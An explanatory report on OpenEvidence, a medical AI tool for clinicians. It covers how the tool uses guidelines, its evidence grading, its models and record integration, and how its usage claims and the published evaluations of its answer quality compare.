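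At the display step, the doctor sees the prose and the references and can open each source, which Nadler says OpenEvidence has offered since early 2023. The links protect patients only if doctors open them. Users can also get an email when new evidence bears on a question they asked before, according to Philip and Kurian. Such an alert would have been useful to a doctor who asked about mammograms in March 2026, a month before ACP changed its advice.

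### A faithful answer about the mammogram

If every step worked, the doctor might read something like this invented answer:

> Guidelines differ on mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 at average risk of breast cancer. In 2026 ACP advised them to discuss the benefits and harms with their doctor, then to have a mammogram every two years if they want one. Since 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended one every two years from age 40. The American College of Radiology recommends one every year. ACP considers the benefit at this age uncertain and gives more weight to false alarms. Its advice does not apply to women who have symptoms, a history of breast cancer or a high-risk lesion, or a high-risk inherited mutation or syndrome, or who had high-dose chest radiation when young.

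The software needs the current versions of at least three documents for this. An answer based only on the Task Force's recommendation could cite it accurately in every sentence and still not tell the doctor that a large body of internists disagrees.

The answer doesn't have to give every guideline equal space. Under the criteria in *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, a response may accept, limit or reject a source if the material justifies it, and a response isn't inconsistent just because its sources conflict. A tool for internists could reasonably put ACP guidance first, but it would need to make clear that it does so and that other guidelines differ.

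### What a licence can change

SCEPTER screens abstracts, which are usually free to read, while full texts often aren't. Nadler gives the example of a dermatologist choosing between two classes of drug, IL-17 and IL-23 inhibitors, for a patient who has both psoriasis and multiple sclerosis. A paper that compares their safety for such a patient won't have that in its title, he says, and the relevant passage may be several pages into a 30-page article. The software can't find that passage if it has only the abstract. Healthcare Brew reported that OpenEvidence has full access to research from the JAMA Network and the *New England Journal of Medicine* through its partnerships with them. Lindeman added that the company puts new material on the platform as soon as publishers release it.

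A licence can also cover tables and flowcharts, which are hard for language models. For example, OpenEvidence added the guidelines, figures and flowcharts of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) to its cancer model under what ASCO's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, called a licence agreement. The guidelines appear within answers, with citations, other peer-reviewed evidence and a link to ASCO's website, where the doctor can read the original.

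Travis Zack, OpenEvidence's chief medical officer and an oncologist, said that clinicians read decision trees naturally but that they "represent a challenge for language models". Much of a flowchart's meaning is in its arrows. If a chart has arrows from "age 40 to 49" to "discuss" and from "age 50 to 74" to "every two years", software that extracts only the words gets four phrases and no indication of which belong together. It might then recommend that the 44-year-old's doctor screen her every two years, and cite the right page.

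Zack said he had worked on training models to combine ASCO's figures and flowcharts with the wider literature. OpenEvidence also said it had thoroughly evaluated whether the system reflects the original evidence accurately, but its announcement gave no results. Showing the original chart is a useful safeguard because the doctor can follow the arrows, but the software still has to pick the right chart.

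Expert knowledge can be supplied as structured data instead of prose or pictures. In September 2026 OpenEvidence agreed to add OncoKB, a database from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. For each genetic change in a tumour, OncoKB lists the effect, the associated treatments and the level of evidence, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. These entries are easier for software to handle than a flowchart because each fact has its own labelled field. A guideline body could publish its recommendations this way, with separate fields for age, risk, advice and date.

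### Looking a guideline up or training on it

When a company uses a guideline for retrieval, the text stays in an index outside the model. Each time someone asks a question, the software copies the relevant passage into the model's input, and the answer can link to that passage. When ACP issues a new version, the company replaces the file, and the next answer can use the new text.

Training on a text adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a model, so the text influences what the model writes later. Nadler compares a trained model to a JPEG, an image format that saves space by discarding detail. This helps explain why a model may reproduce ACP's caution about mammograms but get the ages wrong. The model also doesn't store each document as a file that the company could delete. If it was trained on both the 2019 and the 2026 statements, traces of both remain until further training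 changes them, and it can't reliably identify which one a sentence came from.

Training can still teach a model how specialists reason, which no single document contains. In Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* (2026), Nadler said a patient with several illnesses needs more than a lookup. He said OpenEvidence was training a model with the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) on how oncologists reason in specific situations. He also told Sequoia that the company trains on the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

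OpenEvidence's "integration" has covered both methods. ACP also used the word "integrate", but that doesn't show which method its licence allows. Retrieval matters more for a recommendation that ACP may revise within a year or two.

### EvidenceGrade

A well-written answer can make a handful of case reports sound as convincing as a large trial. In July 2026 OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which gives a letter grade to the evidence behind an answer. Nadler explained in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* that the system first checks whether it can grade the question. It then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. A trained model weighs the study designs, whether the results agree, how precise they are and how directly they apply to the question.

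| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question: randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes |
| C | Weaker designs such as expert opinion, or stronger ones with several serious limitations |
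| D | Case reports, preclinical research, or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

OpenEvidence based EvidenceGrade on GRADE, which ACP's committee also uses, and the two consider some of the same factors. But a GRADE panel works from a systematic review, while EvidenceGrade scores only the papers that the tool's search returned, so a negative trial that the search missed can't lower the letter grade.

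A panel also considers publication bias, the only reason for lowering a rating in BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* that has no clear counterpart in Nadler's account. This bias would be hard for software that reads retrieved papers to detect, because it comes from studies that were never published.

An A from EvidenceGrade differs from a panel's rating of "high certainty". An A requires the best study designs achievable for the question, so a well-run cohort study, which follows patients without assigning their treatment, can earn one. Under GRADE, evidence of that kind starts at low certainty. A guideline's strong recommendation also counts towards an A, whereas panels using GRADE rate the evidence and the recommendation separately.

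For the 44-year-old, the letter would be of limited help. There are large trials of mammography, so the answer might well get a high grade, but that would not settle how to weigh the benefits against the harms. A GRADE panel can make a conditional recommendation, which means the doctor should share the decision with the patient. A single letter for the evidence doesn't show this. Doctors could also confuse it with the B that the Task Force gave its mammography recommendation on its own scale, where the letter refers to the recommendation.

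EvidenceGrade is more useful for questions where no panel has reviewed the evidence. OpenEvidence (2026) pointed out that formal reviews exist for only a fraction of the questions doctors face. The dermatologist with the psoriasis patient probably won't find a guideline on that exact combination of diseases, but she would know from a D grade that the answer rests on a few case reports.

Neither the company's announcement nor Nadler's account gave a figure for how often EvidenceGrade's letter grades agree with expert panels. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* cites earlier attempts to predict the quality of evidence automatically, which reached 60% to 70% accuracy. EvidenceGrade is newer and may do much better. Samuel Finlayson, who helped to lead the work, called it a starting point and a complement to expert appraisal. If ACP has already rated the evidence on a question, a doctor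 has more reason to rely on that rating than on EvidenceGrade's.

### The September 2026 models

In September OpenEvidence released three models to all verified clinicians and a fourth to selected partners. They differ mainly in how long they search, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Osler, the default, answers in under five seconds. Sackett takes around 30 seconds, runs more rounds of searching and is more likely to ask the doctor to clarify the question. Snow is for complicated patients or questions where the evidence is unsettled, and takes about five minutes to write a full report. It replaces DeepConsult, a research agent that OpenEvidence released widely in July 2025, according to Sacra.

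The fourth model, Darwin, is for the hardest cases and for research. It is open only to institutional partners and researchers. OpenEvidence plans to move Darwin's abilities into the other three models as it tests the safeguards.

Further searches can find some of what the first one missed. A first search on mammograms might return only the Task Force's recommendation. If that document mentions that other organisations advise differently, a second search can look for their advice. The tool could also ask the doctor whether the 44-year-old is at average risk, which the literature can't show.

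OpenEvidence says it holds all the models to the same standard of clinical accuracy and that only the time varies. A fast answer may meet that standard but cover less. In a busy clinic most doctors will presumably use the default. The family doctors whom Ely observed spent less than two minutes on a search, on average, so they would usually have had time for Sackett's 30 seconds but not for Snow's five minutes. When guidelines conflict, waiting the extra 25 seconds for Sackett seems worthwhile, but the doctor has to suspect a conflict before choosing to wait.

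### Inside the patient's record

If the software is connected to the EHR, it can add details from the patient's record to the question in the first of the six steps.

The version of OpenEvidence installed varies between hospitals. At the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), which has four campuses and more than 100 clinics, it went live inside the EHR in March 2026. UTMB (2026) reported in September that clinicians open it with their usual hospital login and type questions in ordinary language, and that more than half of them actively use it. The announcement describes easier access to the tool but doesn't mention answers that draw on the patient's data. Peter McCaffrey, who leads AI at UTMB, attributed the growth in use to making the tool easier to use.

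NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) announced in July that it would make the tool available to clinical staff across its 10 hospitals and other sites, together with two affiliated medical schools. It promised answers that take account of the individual patient but did not describe a connection to the patient's record. Cedars-Sinai's version uses patient records, and most questions there now draw on them.

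The free integration offered to every US health system in December is configurable, so hospitals may continue to differ. Pennic says the fuller version can show, for example, several years of a patient's blood pressure readings, survival curves from the original trials, and the hospital's own treatment protocols.

For the 44-year-old, the record could change the answer completely. If it shows that she had high-dose radiation to the chest for lymphoma at 17, she is outside the group that ACP's statement covers. The tool would take the radiation into account even if her busy doctor forgot to mention it.

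But searching a record can fail in the same ways as a literature search. *CliniCARE-Bench* measures how many of the necessary parts of a record an AI system consulted, and counts a search only if it used the correct patient and, where relevant, the correct visit and period. Old radiotherapy notes may be at another hospital or in a scanned letter that the software can't read. If the software finds nothing and treats her as average risk, the answer will look tailored to her but be wrong. A careful answer would state that the software found no mention of chest radiation in the record, and leave the doctor to ask her about it.

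A hospital's own protocols can be another source of disagreement. Cedars-Sinai plans to show its protocols alongside outside evidence, according to Sacra. A hospital whose radiologists favour yearly mammograms from age 40 may have written that into its protocol, and its doctors would then see that instruction next to ACP's advice to let the woman decide. The answer would have to distinguish the hospital's rule from ACP's recommendation.

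## Is OpenEvidence the most popular AI for doctors, and what do they ask it?

OpenEvidence claims to be the most widely used medical AI platform among US physicians. Whether that is true depends on how one counts users and whether a general chatbot such as ChatGPT qualifies as medical AI when a doctor asks it a medical question.

Registration is the loosest measure of popularity. More than 760,000 health professionals had registered with OpenEvidence by December 2025, according to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*. But Doximity, a professional network for doctors with its own AI tool, counts over 85% of US physicians as members, so it would probably have more registrations even if few of those members had ever asked its AI a question. Monthly and daily user counts are stricter, and question counts measure how heavily people use a tool. All these figures come from a company's own records.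 Only surveys can easily compare rivals, and their results depend on who answers.

### The JAMA study

The best counts come from the *JAMA* study, which Vishal Patel and colleagues published on 15 October 2026. They analysed usage data instead of relying on doctors' memories. The data covered about 271 million questions from 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, over the 30 months to June 2026.

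Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study with federal funding, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that three of the authors work for OpenEvidence. The journal is also connected to the company, which licenses JAMA Network content. Iamedicale, a French-language site for Swiss doctors, lists that licence among the study's limits. Patel and the corresponding author, Anupam Jena, also co-wrote *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which uses 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence. These ties are no reason to think the counts are wrong, but outsiders would need the company's cooperation to repeat them.

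The number of clinicians using OpenEvidence each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and Iamedicale reports that 90% of users return the following month. Physicians made up 58.4% of all users and sent 172.1 million questions, or 63.5% of the total, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian account of the study. The rest of the questions came from nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and others.

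Younger doctors use the tool most relative to their numbers. Physicians within ten years of graduation used it 2.54 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict, and residents and fellows, who are still training, used it 1.84 times as much. The researchers suspect that younger doctors are more at ease with digital tools, and that the way doctors acquire knowledge is changing.

Cancer and blood specialists, internists and family doctors sent the most questions relative to their numbers. Ophthalmologists, orthopaedic surgeons and radiologists sent far fewer.

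Many questions fell outside the doctor's own field. The share ranged from 35% to 88% by specialty and was highest in emergency medicine. Among surgeons, 70% of questions were on nonsurgical topics, according to Common Sense Family Doctor. This is probably less alarming than it sounds, because emergency doctors largely treat conditions that other specialists also cover, and surgeons have to manage a patient's diabetes and blood thinners around an operation. Still, a doctor is less likely to spot a wrong answer outside her field.

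The researchers used a large language model to sort the questions by purpose and topic. The model classified 38.8 million questions, according to Gesund.at.

| Purpose | Share of physicians' questions |
|---|---|
| Clinical decisions, all kinds | 51.9% |
| – of which treatment and management | 33.1% |
| – of which diagnosis | 13.9% |
| Information about drugs | 14.1% |

Questions about treatment, diagnosis and drugs together come to 61.1%, more than the total for clinical decisions, so at least some of the drug questions must fall outside that category. The rest included general medical knowledge, searches for studies or guidelines, teaching materials, professional development, and paperwork such as letters appealing an insurer's refusal to pay.

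Common Sense Family Doctor describes the 51.9% as questions tied to a specific patient care decision. But according to an editorial published with the study, the data can't separate questions asked during a visit from those a doctor asks while preparing for the day's patients or studying. The study didn't examine whether the answers were right, whether clinicians found them useful, or what happened to patients. The editorial says doctors' frequent returns to the tool suggest that they value it, "but engagement is not evidence of patient benefit".

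The editorial also warns that an answer with citations can still be wrong, and that nobody yet knows whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or spare them the effort that would have taught them to reason.

### How often does a clinician ask?

The 952,008 clinicians asked 271 million questions over 30 months, an average of about 285 each, or between nine and ten a month. This monthly average poorly describes almost anyone who uses the tool, because it spreads each clinician's questions over all 30 months, including those before they joined. A doctor who started in April 2026 and asked 40 questions a month would have asked 120 by the end of June, which averages to four a month over the full period.

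Patel's team avoided this by counting only months when a clinician was active. On that basis, the average rose from 18 questions a month at the start of the period to just under 40 at the end. Over the whole period, it was 37.1 for physicians and 44.5 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Physicians sent about 309 questions each, at 37.1 per active month, so they averaged a little over eight active months out of a possible 30. The typical physician in the study was therefore a fairly recent user. Other clinicians sent fewer questions, about 250 each, although the nurse practitioners and physician assistants among them asked more per month than physicians did. Presumably many of these other clinicians joined even later.

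The average per active month is also biased, because it leaves out the months when a registered doctor didn't use the tool, and a minority of very heavy users can raise it well above what is typical for most doctors.

### Do 40% of US physicians use it every day?

When OpenEvidence announced its agreement with the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, it said that more than 40% of US physicians use the tool "daily, on average". In a July 2026 press release about a Stanford-Harvard study, OpenEvidence (2026) raised this to "the majority of physicians". datadrivenmed notes that the company has published no method for the 40% figure.

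OpenEvidence told NBC News, for *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, that about 65% of US doctors, or roughly 650,000, use its tool. That implies a total of about a million doctors, which can be used to convert the study's user count into a percentage of physicians. The study had 703,265 users in June. If 58.4% of them were physicians, the same as the overall share, that is about 411,000 physicians.

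| Who counted | Period | Physicians | Share of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* study | Any time in 30 months | 556,200 | 56% |
| *JAMA* study (estimate) | June 2026 | About 411,000 | 41% |
| Company, to NBC News | April 2026 | About 650,000 | 65% |
| Company, with the obstetricians | Average day | Over 400,000 | Over 40% |
| Company, July release | Average day | Over 500,000 | Over 50% |

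The daily claims don't fit the study. For 400,000 physicians to use the tool on an average day, nearly all of the 411,000 who the study implies used it in June would have had to use it every day. The July claim fits even less well, because it puts more physicians on the tool in a day than the study implies for a whole month. Even if all 411,000 used it daily, they would be a majority of US physicians only if the country had fewer than about 822,000.

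The figure given to NBC News is also hard to reconcile with the study, which counted about 94,000 fewer physicians even though it covered a much longer period that ended two months later. The company may count as doctors some people whom the researchers categorized differently or excluded.

The company's figures for questions match the study much better. In the study, 703,265 users averaged just under 40 questions each in June, or about 28 million in total. OpenEvidence told NBC News of almost 27 million "clinical encounters" in April, and MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone* reports one million consultations in one day. These figures are comparable only if an "encounter" or "consultation" means a question rather than a patient.

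Based on those totals, physicians' 63.5% share would be roughly 600,000 questions a day. If physicians who open the tool ask an average of three questions that day, about 200,000 use it on an average day, or 20% of a million. Three is only an assumption, but the average would have to be one and a half for the share to reach 40%.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It covered 1,692 physicians in January and early February. Fierce Healthcare reported that only 39% used any AI to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from the previous survey. Some may have counted OpenEvidence under another use, but it is still unlikely that more than 40% were using it every day.

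The claim may have begun as a count of all users, not daily ones. In 2025 the company's chief medical officer spoke of more than 400,000 physicians using the tool, which is also 40% of a million, and "using" could easily have become "using daily" in a later press release. Sermo, an online network for doctors, has since made the claim sound like a survey result, writing that by mid-2025 over 40% of US physicians "reported using it daily".

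### The Stanford-Harvard study

The July press release instead cited an independent study in which, according to the headline, physicians choose OpenEvidence "Over Every Other AI Chatbot Combined." The study is Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues' *First, do NOHARM* (2025), to which the team added an experiment with doctors in April 2026. The experiment mainly tested whether AI helps generalists write better treatment plans, and which tool they preferred was secondary.

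The team recruited 101 physicians through social media and the mailing lists of academic medical centres. They included 46 internists, 32 family doctors and 21 emergency doctors, and about half worked at academic centres. Each wrote plans for six cases adapted from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For two cases, the doctors could use the internet and reference works but no AI. For two more, they had a chat window to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. For the last two, they could use anything they liked, and afterwards they listed every resource they had used.

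That last condition produced 202 responses. Doctors reported using OpenEvidence in 22.3% of them and external chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 19.8%, according to OpenEvidence. Those percentages work out to 45 and 40 responses. With so few, the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points either way, so the study can't establish which was used more.

The headline also drops the word "external", which matters because doctors also used the GPT-5.4 assistant that the research team provided. Wu and colleagues record 222 cases in which a doctor sent that assistant at least one message. These came from 72 doctors, who each had only two cases in the part of the experiment built around the assistant, so that part accounts for at most 144. The other 78 or more presumably came from the part where doctors could use any tool, since the remaining part allowed no AI.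 If so, doctors with a free choice used GPT-5.4 in at least 78 of 202 responses, compared with 45 for OpenEvidence.

In OpenEvidence's defence, doctors may have used the assistant only because it was to hand. But that convenience weakens the evidence in both directions. The company calls the result "real world data" on what physicians trust, although the doctors were writing up study cases at a computer with no patient waiting. The same press release says the study's benchmark results "should be taken with a grain of salt", and that caution applies to the 45 and the 40 as well.

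The study seems to be independent of OpenEvidence. A Stanford seed grant helped pay for it, and its senior researchers have funding from the National Institutes of Health, another federal agency and private foundations. Several contributors disclose paid work for companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, but none discloses a tie to OpenEvidence.

### ChatGPT, UpToDate and Doximity

General chatbots lead in the largest 2026 survey that names products. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports the March responses of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, who could name more than one tool.

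| Tool | Physicians using it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 83% |
| Gemini | 50% |
| OpenEvidence | 36% |
| UpToDate with AI search | 32% |

UpToDate is a long-established medical reference work from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. OpenEvidence's lead over it is four points, or about 47 doctors.

The survey isn't a fair test of a claim about the US because it also covered doctors in Britain, Canada, China, Germany, France and Italy. According to Gesund.at, OpenEvidence pulled out of the European Union in the spring of 2026. OpenEvidence's share among the American doctors was probably well above 36%. ChatGPT's 83% may also include doctors who use it for letters and summaries but wouldn't ask it about a drug dose.

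A small survey of American hospital doctors found the opposite. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed 54 hospitalists, who care for patients during a hospital stay and are mostly internists. Of these, 28 (51.9%) named OpenEvidence and four (7.4%) named ChatGPT. The researchers work at Emory University in Atlanta, and 54 doctors can't represent the country, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

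There is even less evidence about Doximity. EMARKETER doesn't list it among the leading tools. OpenEvidence makes a point of saying that the Stanford-Harvard team released no figure for Doximity's AI tool, but that doesn't mean no doctors use it.

The company's own description, which is about medical AI platforms, is therefore plausible for the US. There is little evidence for the much stronger claim in its July release that more American doctors use OpenEvidence "than use all other AI platforms combined". In April 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT for Clinicians free to US health professionals, as Fitt Insider's *Clinical AI Hits a Tipping Point* (2026) reported. The AMA and EMARKETER surveys both took place before that, so they don't reflect any doctors who have switched since.

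### What internists ask

ACP writes chiefly for internists, who are among the heaviest users of OpenEvidence relative to their numbers. If their questions resemble those of physicians in general, about a third concern treatment and one in seven concerns diagnosis. This mix suits ACP's guidelines, which mostly advise on which treatment to try first. Treatment questions include how to help a 52-year-old who can't sleep because of hot flushes, and whether to prescribe semaglutide or tirzepatide.

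The cases that Wu and colleagues collected are examples of the harder questions doctors might ask. They came from a database of 4,356 written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked a specialist for advice. The cases cover ten of the specialties those doctors consulted most, and all but dermatology and neurology are branches of internal medicine. One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wants to continue the treatment. An internist could well ask OpenEvidence about her case, and ACP's advice on common conditions would not help.

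So ACP's material will probably help internists most with their everyday work, some of which they already know. It may make more difference to surgeons with a question about blood pressure, or to nurse practitioners in clinics with no internist to ask. These users are unlikely to read *Annals of Internal Medicine*, and together they send a large share of the questions.

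## How good are OpenEvidence's answers, and do they improve care?

Researchers have tested OpenEvidence a good deal on exams and on the quality of its answers, but much less on how it affects doctors' decisions. Apparently nobody has yet tested whether patients do better. Good exam scores don't guarantee better care. A tool can pass a medical exam and still give a doctor a wrong answer, the doctor may ignore a correct answer or have made the same decision without it, and even a better decision may not make the patient healthier.

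### Examination scores

In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin model got the first perfect score on MedQA, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

Three months earlier, Krithik Vishwanath, Anton Alyakin and colleagues from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin had published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026) in *Nature Medicine*. The study compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models on MedQA and on 500 items from HealthBench, which measures how far a model's replies agree with expert clinicians. OpenEvidence scored 448 out of 500 on MedQA. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some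 assessments* reports the scores.

| | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, OpenEvidence finished three questions behind Claude, which could easily be luck. Gemini's lead of 39 questions is too large for that.

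The study's peer reviewers pointed out that general models may have been trained on the test questions and answers. Nadler called this an "obvious data contamination issue" in an email to Spichak (2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). The objection is fair, but it also applies to his own company's perfect score in September, because MedQA has been public since 2021 and Darwin could have been trained on it too.

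Even a score achieved without memorized answers leaves a lot untested. An exam question supplies all the facts the candidate needs and lists the possible answers, only one of which is correct. The doctor with the 44-year-old patient has no such list, and the main guidelines disagree about whether the patient needs a mammogram. The exam also doesn't check citations, and most doctors can't use the model that got the perfect score.

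### Answers to doctors' own questions

At the reviewers' request, Vishwanath's team added 100 questions that physicians had asked an AI chatbot. Twelve clinicians rated the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer. The three general models scored higher than the two clinical tools on average and on most individual questions. The clinical tools did about as well as Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. TechTarget reports that the researchers still considered the clinical tools "likely safe for routine use".

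Writing style may explain some of that gap. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies medical AI at MIT and had no part in the study, told Spichak that this kind of overall rating favours general models because they write more fluently. But OpenEvidence did worst not only on clarity, which is partly a matter of taste, but also on leaving out clinical content, which style doesn't explain, according to *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026).

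OpenEvidence attacked the study on social media, as AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reported, and wrote to the journal's editors asking for a retraction and a public apology. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for a connection to OpenEvidence to power a competing product of their own and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who led the work, told Spichak that his team stands by the results and disclosed its relevant interests as the journal requires. If the company's account is right, readers would have wanted to know about the request, but the twelve clinicians still rated the answers without knowing which tool had written them.

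UpToDate called the sample small and impossible to reproduce. The researchers did publish only their scoring guide and some of the 100 questions.

Later in June, Feng and colleagues published the opposite result. They took 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in one week and had 149 American physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each physician saw two unlabelled answers to a question in their own specialty and, on each of five criteria, chose the better one or called them equal.

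The researchers scored each system by its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, for example, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5 and lost 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 points. The table gives each system's win difference against the other three.

| Win difference (points) | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
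|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Usefulness in care | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence did better on every measure, though often only slightly. When the researchers counted only answers that a physician called "much better", its lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

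OpenEvidence sent the invitations, collected the ratings and paid the physicians, but the researchers, who have no affiliation with the company, analysed the data without knowing which system was which. About one in 80 of the 12,000 physicians invited finished, and those who did may have liked OpenEvidence more than those who didn't. Loyalty can't fully explain the result, though, because physicians without an OpenEvidence account also rated it the most accurate, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among account holders.

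A bigger weakness is that the physicians typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, reading two answers and giving five ratings, so few can have opened the references. A specialist will spot many mistakes immediately but could miss a wrong number that looks plausible. The ratings therefore show only which answer looked more accurate to someone who knows the field. Longer answers also had an advantage, since every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter.

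Two blinded studies from the same month disagreed, and one likely reason is that they used different sets of questions. Vishwanath's team used questions that physicians had asked ChatGPT, and Feng's team used questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users, who have presumably learned what it is good at.

That doesn't explain the conflicting results on HealthBench, which both studies used. In the first, three AI models did the grading, and OpenEvidence trailed badly. In the second, physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and preferred OpenEvidence's, by 14.1 points on accuracy. The use of AI graders doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Feng's team found that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, but when the researchers gave AI models the same pairs of answers as the physicians, the models mostly rated OpenEvidence's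 best too.

The scoring method may matter more, since grading one answer against fixed criteria is a different task from choosing the better of two. OpenEvidence may also have improved between the studies, as Vishwanath's team first submitted its paper in December 2025 and Feng's team tested the version of 15 June 2026. Newer rivals can't explain the reversal, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies and ranked above OpenEvidence in one and below it in the other. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenEvidence have all released newer models since, so neither ranking covers what a doctor would use today.

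The Stanford-Harvard team tested harder questions, the 100 cases adapted from requests for a specialist's advice. A panel of 29 physicians had rated how much good or harm would come from each of 4,249 things a doctor might do in those cases. Wu and colleagues then used AI software to check each system's advice against those ratings. Advice could lose marks for including something harmful or leaving out something the patient needed.

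Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a necessary test. Doctors will find omissions especially hard to catch because everything the answer does say is correct.

Four clinical tools that search the literature before answering had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they beat the four best general models. There were no significant differences among the four, so the result supports this type of tool rather than OpenEvidence in particular. Part of the advantage may come from instructions the companies build into their products. When the researchers asked every system to be thorough, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse.

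The team also typed some cases into the products by hand, as a doctor would. Wherever it had both results, the typed version scored lower than the automated connection used for the main results. The two tests took place weeks apart, so the products may have changed in between. Feng's team also used an automated connection to OpenEvidence, so doctors who type their questions may be getting slightly worse answers than these studies suggest.

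In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians put their questions to the company's own product, DoxGPT, and to a rival such as OpenEvidence or ChatGPT, and compared the replies. Those with a preference chose DoxGPT more than twice as often as the rival. But the physicians had typed the questions into each tool themselves, so they knew which was which. Another finding is more believable because it does little for Doximity's sales. In 67% of the 1,315 comparisons, physicians called the clinical answers nearly the same or one only a bit better.

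### Do the citations support the answers?

OpenEvidence's main selling point over an ordinary chatbot is its references. Two measures of their quality are citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to, and citation recall, the share of an answer's statements that have a supporting citation.

Suppose an answer about hot flushes makes eight statements and has ten citations. A checker reads all ten sources and finds that eight support the statements they are attached to, so precision is 80%. Some of those eight citations support the same statement, so only six of the eight statements are supported, and recall is 75%. The tool could raise its precision to 100% by keeping only its two safest citations, but recall would then drop to 25%, and the doctor would have no source for most of the answer.

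An answer can score 100% on both precision and recall and still be bad. For example, it would do so if every sentence faithfully reported ACP's 2019 mammography statement, even though that advice is seven years old. Neither measure detects omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in Wu's study.

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies published up to January 2026, found that the tool avoided invented citations, a well-known fault of chatbots, but sometimes misinterpreted the real papers it cited. Such mistakes lower precision, and a doctor who only glances at the reference list won't see them.

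None of the large 2026 comparisons measured precision or recall. The clinicians in the *Nature Medicine* study rated other qualities, and Wu's team left citations out. Feng and colleagues asked about the quality of sources and ease of checking, but two-thirds of their physicians saw only the text of each answer and had to judge the sources from what it mentioned. Among the third who also saw the citations, OpenEvidence's lead grew from 38.8 to 59.3 points on sources and from 26.2 to 59.7 on ease of checking.

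Physicians clearly have a good impression of OpenEvidence's references. To check whether the references support the sentences that cite them, someone would have to open each one, which is slow but not difficult. Outsiders could start with the questions and answers from Feng's team, which has published all of them.

### Wrong doses and a missing diagnosis

Jessica Bergsbaken, who teaches pharmacy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and her colleagues found that OpenEvidence made mistakes in dosing a heart drug. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes the dose as dangerously high. OpenEvidence also summarised research that didn't apply when it was asked about managing a miscarriage. Bergsbaken advises using such tools alongside other resources.

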